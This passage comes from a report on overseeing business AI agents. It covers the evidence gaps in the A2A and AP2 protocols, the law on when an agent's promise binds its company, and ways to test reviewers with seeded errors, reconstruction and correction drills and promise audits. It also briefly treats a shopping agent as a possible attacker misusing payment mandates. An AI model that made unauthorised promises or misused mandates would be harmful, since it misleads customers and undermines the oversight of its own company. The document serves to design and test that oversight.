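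| The customer relied on M4 | Nothing, unless the customer shares its records | What it promised to others |

A2A has standard signatures for agent cards but none for messages. Encryption protects M4 in transit, but a court or an arbitrator can't use it to verify the text afterwards. If the customer produced a copy of M4 that promised 2,000 units, each company would have only its own log to support its version. Messages also have no standard timestamp field, so each company has to record the time itself.

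The task's history is a poor substitute for a log. The server, here the customer's agent, decides which messages to keep in it and could leave out M4. The specification also forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that a reply in the form of a plain message ends the interaction, so if the customer's agent answers M4 that way, there is no task history.

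The wholesaler could improve this by having the customer's agent ask for the quotation. The sales agent would then act as the server and could return its promise as an artifact with an identifier. Both companies should still save their own copies, because a server may delete old tasks.

Repeated messages are another risk. Suppose the connection drops just after the sales agent sends M4, so the agent sends the offer again. A2A lets the receiving agent use message identifiers to detect duplicates but doesn't require it to, so the customer's agent might record two offers of 1,000 units. An offer number in the text would help prevent this.

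*Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends that both sides log the task identifier and pass trace identifiers with their requests. Two companies that do this could join their records after a failure, if both agree to share them.

As Ghumare notes, A2A doesn't define what an agent's skills mean. Nor does it define phrases such as "by Friday". Companies can define such terms with an extension, which adds defined fields to messages. The wholesaler could publish one for delivery terms and mark it as required, so that its agent refuses any client that doesn't support it. If the extension isn't marked as required, an agent that doesn't recognise the requested version should ignore it and carry on, and the two companies would again have to guess what the other meant.

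### What a signed payment authorisation adds

Existing payment systems assume that a person uses a trusted website or app directly. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to show that a buyer really did authorise its agent to make a purchase. The signed authorisations in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* are called mandates. A purchase without a person present would work like this:

1. The customer's purchasing manager approves limits, such as a maximum price, on a screen that no language model controls. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
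2. The wholesaler sends a signed checkout that sets out the purchase.
3. The customer's agent signs two mandates for that exact checkout, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A hash ties both to the checkout.
4. The wholesaler checks the purchase against the manager's limits, and the payment companies check the payment. Ordinary program code must do this checking, even where a language model handles the conversation.
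5. The wholesaler and its payment processor return signed receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

If the manager is present, they can approve the finished checkout instead. AP2 works inside a separate shopping protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). When both sides support these mandates, UCP requires the seller to sign every checkout response and refuse any order without a mandate.

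In a dispute, the overseer could use these signed records to prove what the wholesaler offered for sale, what limits the manager set, and that the purchase fell within them. They are much stronger evidence than two unsigned logs because an outsider can check the signatures without trusting either company's records.

AP2 makes the merchant responsible for accurate stock information, but the signatures don't show that the goods exist. The mandates prove the buyer's authority, while the problem with M4 is on the seller's side. They also wouldn't show the blocker in M1. AP2 doesn't prescribe what the checkout contains, so the checkout might omit the delivery date or preserve the words "by Friday" in signed form.

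Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover how one shopping agent delegates a mandate to another. It also leaves companies to decide how to resolve disputes, how long to keep the evidence and how to retrieve it. One safeguard depends partly on the shopping agent's own behaviour. The agent must not present another open mandate, which contains the manager's limits, until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, the payment provider would be wise to track for itself which limits the agent has already used.

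AP2 has also had little practical use. Lumar, a software vendor, listed early pilots in July 2026 but no verified production use by an outside company. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to Ghumare, but that figure doesn't show how many use it for binding orders.

### When an agent's promise binds its company

Whether the wholesaler has to honour M4 depends on whether national law treats the sales agent's message as the company's own. Even perfect proof that the agent sent M4 doesn't settle this.

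The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation, and it has force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the automated system did. The contracting companies can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the company that uses the system to take such actions, even if the outcome was unexpected. An exception applies if that company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this.

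By these rules, M4 would probably bind the wholesaler once the customer accepted it. The wholesaler uses the sales agent to make offers, and an offer of 1,000 units looks ordinary to an outsider. An offer of a million units might not bind the wholesaler. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, also allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person is aware of it.

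A company may have to honour an automated deal even when its terms are absurd. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing trades that automated programs made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew, because the program followed fixed rules. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody writes its individual offers in advance.

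A company can also be liable for a false statement that never became a term of a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

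The two kinds of claim differ in what the customer has to prove and what it can recover.

| | Binding contract | Negligent misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The customer accepts M4 | The sales agent writes "We have 1,400 in stock" and the customer turns down another supplier |
| What the customer has to show | An agreement the law attributes to the wholesaler, and a failure to perform it | A duty of care, a false statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a loss |
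| Whether being careful is a defence | Usually not | Usually yes |
| Usual aim of compensation | To put the customer where performance would have put it | To put the customer where it would have been without the statement |

Suppose M4 set a price of $10 per unit and the customer has to buy the missing 860 units elsewhere for $12 each. The customer's contract claim would be for 860 × $2, or $1,720. Suppose instead there was no contract, but the customer relied on the stock statement and turned down an offer of 860 units at $11 each. If it later pays $12 per unit, it loses 860 × $1, or $860.

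*Moffatt* is weak authority for a dispute like this one. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the passenger was a consumer. A court might expect a business with its own purchasing agent to check more before relying on a statement. But legislation has moved in the same direction as *Moffatt*. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, though other defences remain available. There is still little case law on promises between two language-model agents.

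*Moffatt* shows why overseers should move factual statements to outsiders out of the lowest review tier. If the sales agent repeats "1,400 available" to a customer, the statement can lead to a claim even if the agent promises nothing.

### Which measures need the other company's consent

The wholesaler can start some of the useful measures on its own, but their full benefit usually depends on the customer.

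| Measure | What the wholesaler can do alone | What needs the customer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | State the event, place and time in every promise | Common definitions that both agents must use |
| Signed receipts | Sign its own offers and keep copies | Signed receipts in return, and a period for which both sides keep them |
| Promise and spending limits | Cap what its own agents can offer or spend | A rule that larger offers don't bind anyone until a person confirms them |
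| Human contacts | Name someone who can correct an offer | A person at the customer who can accept the correction |
| Corrections and disputes | Send corrections and pause new offers | Response times, evidence to exchange, and who decides if the two disagree |

A receipt is most useful if the customer's agent also records how it understands the promise. For M4, the receipt could contain the offer number, a hash of the text, the quantity, the place and the deadline. It should state whether the customer has accepted the offer or only received it. If the customer's entry is "at our depot by Friday" and the wholesaler's is "leaves our warehouse by Friday", a simple program can flag the difference before anyone loads a truck. Each company should keep the copy that the other signed, so that neither can change the terms unnoticed.

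A limit on what the wholesaler's agent may promise gives the wholesaler less legal protection if the customer doesn't know about it. In many countries, a company can be bound by a promise that its representative appeared to have authority to make. The wholesaler should therefore tell the customer about the limit in advance, and preferably write it into a contract. The model law allows this by letting the companies agree on how to attribute their systems' actions.

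The wholesaler can't access the other agent's memory, so the agreed route for corrections has to make up for that. The customer could agree to confirm within, say, two hours that it has changed its order records and warned anyone it passed the promise on to, without revealing who they are. The confirmation should come from the named person, who also needs the authority to release the wholesaler from part of the order.

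These measures follow from the gaps in the protocols and the law, and they still need testing between real companies. A small wholesaler may be unable to get a large customer to agree to them, but it can still restrict automatic offers to small quantities and have a person approve the rest. It can also write offers that need no shared dictionary. After the recount, a better M4 would read: "We offer 140 units, ready for unloading at your depot by 17:00 local time on Friday. This offer is open until noon tomorrow. Please contact our sales manager if any of these details are wrong."

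## Testing whether the oversight works

If the wholesaler's dashboard shows no alerts for a month, either the agents made no serious errors or the overseer missed them, and the dashboard doesn't show which.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often failures give no immediate warning by deliberately damaging messages between agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% had continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The rate varied with the type of damage.

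| Damage to the message | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence delivered too late or not at all | 0% |

M2 most resembles the first row, because it looked like a normal message but lacked the warning.

A correct final result can also hide a problem. In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence, and the final answer still matched the expected one. The researchers counted the run as a failure because the evidence was incomplete, but it would have passed if they had graded only the answer.

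These runs show what a dashboard can omit, but they had no human overseer, so they don't show which errors a person would miss. To measure that, the company has to know where the errors are, which is easiest if it plants them itself.

### Four tests and their measures

The first three tests below use seeded errors, which are mistakes the company introduces on purpose to see whether the overseer catches them.

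| Test | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The company plants mistakes in inputs and handoffs | Share caught, time to catch, false alarms |
| Reconstruction drill | An investigator explains a failed run whose cause the company already knows | Accuracy, time taken, handoffs missed |
| Correction drill | The overseer withdraws a false statement after agents have used it | Share of affected agents and records actually corrected |
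| Promise audit | Someone reads a sample of messages and lists the promises | Promises missing from the ledger, and entries with no promise behind them |

A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the records contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but nobody used it. The error was detected in a third of the runs, but in none of those was the wrong information removed as a result. The sample excludes runs that were saved by a correction, so it can't show how often corrections work. But the findings are a good reason to measure detection and correction separately.

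### Planting errors in inputs and handoffs

Engineers call this method fault injection. In a multi-agent system, a program can intercept a message and change it before the receiver reads it. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tracing tool can do this at one chosen handoff. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that changes what a tool returns to an agent. Across five agent set-ups, the agents passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned poor data. A company that injected only crashes and timeouts would therefore get an overly favourable result.

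These experiments tested the agents. To test the oversight, the company introduces the same kind of fault while the usual reviewers handle their usual workload, and records what the reviewers do.

The wholesaler could seed an error in an input by adding a zero to a warehouse count, and in a handoff by deleting the words "unconfirmed; recount before committing more than 500". It needs both kinds of error because a reviewer who compares M2 with M1 will notice the missing warning but not a count that was already wrong in M1.

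The most harmful errors differ from task to task. In one of Zhou and colleagues' team layouts, altered content made 99.6% of shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Missing content made 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs fail. The wholesaler should therefore base its seeded errors on its own mistakes and near misses.

*SSCBench* (Zhou et al., 2026), which examines when fault-injection tests count as valid evidence, injects a fault only after the agent has solved the same task without one. Otherwise, an unrelated failure might be attributed to the fault. It also excludes 318 of the 16,200 planned faults because they never reached their target. By the same logic, a seed that never reached the reviewer shouldn't count as a miss.

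Sometimes the agents recover before a reviewer needs to act. A tool result went missing in 110 of Zhou and colleagues' runs. In 82 of these, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The company should list such cases separately instead of crediting or blaming the overseer.

The test should also give the overseer a fair chance to catch the error. *SSCBench* records whether evidence against a false fact arrives before an agent first relies on it. If the only evidence against a planted false count is a recount that arrives after M4, a reviewer may have read everything carefully and still let the promise through.

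The time to catch an error should run from when this evidence becomes available to when the overseer stops the affected work. M4 goes out 35 seconds after M1, so catching the error at 40 seconds is too late to prevent the promise. The company should report the share of errors caught before the promise separately from the share caught eventually.

The same report should include the false-alarm rate, because otherwise a reviewer who stopped every message would appear perfect. If reviewers stop 12 of 400 acceptable messages, their false-alarm rate is 3%.

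### What 31 catches out of 40 show

Suppose the overseers catch 31 of 40 seeded errors, or 77.5%. Another 40 would probably give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of underlying catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.775 and n = 40, the result is 0.751 ± 0.126, or about 62% to 88%. If the overseers caught 310 of 400, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 73% to 81%.

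An overall catch rate can hide a weakness in catching one kind of error. If half the seeded errors were extra zeros and half were deleted warnings, the 31 catches might be 18 extra zeros and 13 deleted warnings. The catch rate for deleted warnings would be 65%, with an interval of about 43% to 82%.

The formula also assumes that the seeds are independent. If forty seeds all repeat the same error, such as an extra zero, and one reviewer sees them all on a quiet morning, the results provide less information than the interval suggests. Reid and colleagues define reliability as consistent success across repeated trials, so measuring it for overseers means testing different people on different shifts.

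The catch rate from the seeded test doesn't show how common real errors are. Overseers who catch 77.5% of errors will miss about two if 10,000 messages contain 10 errors, and 45 if they contain 200.

The test result also doesn't apply to errors unlike the planted ones. If none of the 40 planted errors involved two agents using "available" in different senses, the test provides no evidence about whether overseers would notice that. And an error that occurs once a year may be harder to catch than one the company plants every day, because people search differently when they rarely find anything.

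### Running the drills and the promise audit

In a reconstruction drill, testers plant an error in a run, and an investigator uses the run's records to find where the error started and how it spread. The testers already know the correct answer because they planted the error. This is safer than relying on someone's later judgement, because in the 95 failures that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, faults often entered before the step that people had labelled decisive.

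Finding the source and tracing the path need separate scores, because an investigator who names M1 and M4 but overlooks the planning agent has found the source but missed two handoffs. The company also has to decide beforehand whether the right answer is the false number or the lost warning, since attribution benchmarks differ on this. Some drills should leave out a necessary record. In those drills, an investigator passes by reporting that the log doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, and fails by naming a culprit anyway.

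In a correction drill, the company plants a false count in a separate copy of the system and lets the agents work with it for a while. Because the company planted the count, it can trace every place the count reached. The score is the share of those places that the overseer corrects. If the count reached the six places described earlier, from the planning agent's context to the customer's agent, and the overseer corrected four but missed the sales agent's memory and the customer, the score would be 67%. The report should also name the missed places, because leaving a customer with the false count matters more than leaving it in a summary. The company runs the same checks as after a real correction, including the one after the next compaction.

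In a promise audit, a reader marks every promise in a random sample of messages without seeing the ledger. Suppose the reader finds 24 promises in 300 messages, and the ledger contains 21 of them. The ledger's estimated coverage is then 87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. Someone should also check a sample of ledger entries against the original messages, because the first check can't reveal entries for promises that nobody made. Promises to customers are rare among routine messages, so the company may need to sample messages to customers more heavily and report those results separately.

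### How seeding affects the people who search

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners, a method called threat image projection. Software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners notice. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport.

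One purpose of testing is to make threats less rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried several obvious remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these also increased false alarms.

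Planting errors throughout the work can also help reviewers catch real ones, but mainly those of the same kind. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. They found more of the rare real targets when the researchers mixed in extra images that always contained a target. When there were two possible targets and only one appeared in the extra images, students didn't get better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often. If the wholesaler plants only extra zeros, its reviewers may learn to check numbers and overlook missing warnings.

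It is less clear whether seeding improves people's ability to recognise errors or only makes them more willing to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't consistently change.

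In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told participants about the seeds, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read each image, seeding increased both correct detections and false alarms in the more realistic of two experiments, but it did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with a target from those without. Only 13 first readers saw the seeds, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. False alarms stayed very low in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but the shapes were much easier to tell apart than a sound message and a misleading one.

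Feedback can make reviewers more or less willing to report errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report targets when they got feedback after every image, probably because it kept confirming that most images contained none. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on the seeded images, especially missed ones. This is compatible with Caruso's finding, because feedback limited to seeds makes errors seem more common. The wholesaler should therefore give reviewers prompt feedback on each seed.

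If the company seeds errors for one week and then stops, its reviewers may become less alert, which would make the measured 77.5% catch rate too high for the rest of the year. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, so a small, steady supply of seeds is better. These experiments all used images rather than agents' messages, so a company should check whether its own reviewers show the same pattern.

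### When overseers recognise the tests

An overseer who can spot planted errors may get a high score and still miss real ones. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 test images and found 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats fitted badly into the picture, and others were where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate on test images probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those with high rates also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

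Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected inside bags. The researchers suggest projecting threats into bags more often, but keeping some in trays so that screeners keep checking trays. They also describe a system that combines the images in advance so that someone can check their quality.

The wholesaler can do much the same by planting most of its seeded errors in busy, ordinary handoffs and a few in simple ones. It should copy the wording of real mistakes and send the seeded errors through the usual software at random times. Before the test, experienced reviewers who won't take part can try to pick them out of a mixed set. If the reviewers do better than guessing, the seeded errors need revising. Participants should know that the company seeds errors, but not when or where.

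Labels can also reveal that a test is under way. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool marks every altered step in the trace as an injected fault, which helps with the analysis. The label must not appear on the reviewer's screen or in the agents' contexts.

### When seeded errors reach real work

The fake gun images used to test airport baggage screeners exist only on a screen, but an agent can make a real promise based on a false stock count planted as a test. Drills that test whether errors get corrected need the error to spread, so they should be run in a copy of the system with a simulated customer and haulier.

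During live tests, the harness should hold back every promise, booking and memory entry that depends on the seeded error. Agents sometimes omit their sources, so holding back all outgoing promises about the affected product is safer while the test runs. When the reviewer catches the error or a time limit expires, the harness restores the correct message and reveals the test. Someone must then look for leftover copies of the seeded value, as they would after a real error.

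The wholesaler can make the test safer by choosing a product whose stock has already been confirmed, say at 1,400 units, by a second count hidden from the agents and reviewers. Deleting the recount warning from that product's report would still be a fair test, because a reviewer who reads the report should object. If the safeguards failed and the sales agent promised 1,000 units, the wholesaler could still deliver them. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it works only for missing warnings, not for false counts.

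### How much evidence to require

The amount of testing should depend on how much harm a missed error could do. Even if overseers catch all 40 seeded errors, the lower end of the confidence interval for their catch rate is only 91%. It reaches 95% if they catch 73 out of 73, or 109 out of 110. A company that can't run that many tests can instead further restrict what its agents may promise without approval.

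The following table is a proposal based on these sources, not a standard. The numbers of drills and sample sizes are judgements that a company should adjust to its own risks.

| Evidence | Low stakes, such as internal stock planning | High stakes, such as large promises to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 40 a year across the main handoffs, with the catch rate and its interval | At least 73 a year of the most harmful type, with the lower end of the interval at 95% or more for catches before the promise |
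| False alarms | Rate on sound messages at normal workload | The same, and also at peak workload |
| Reconstruction drills | Two a year | Ten a year, some with a record missing |
| Correction drills | One a year, with every internal record corrected | Four a year, including a simulated customer and a check after compaction |
| Promise audit | 100 random messages a year | 300 messages to customers every quarter, with two independent readers |
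| Repeat tests | After a major change of model or workflow | Before such a change goes live |
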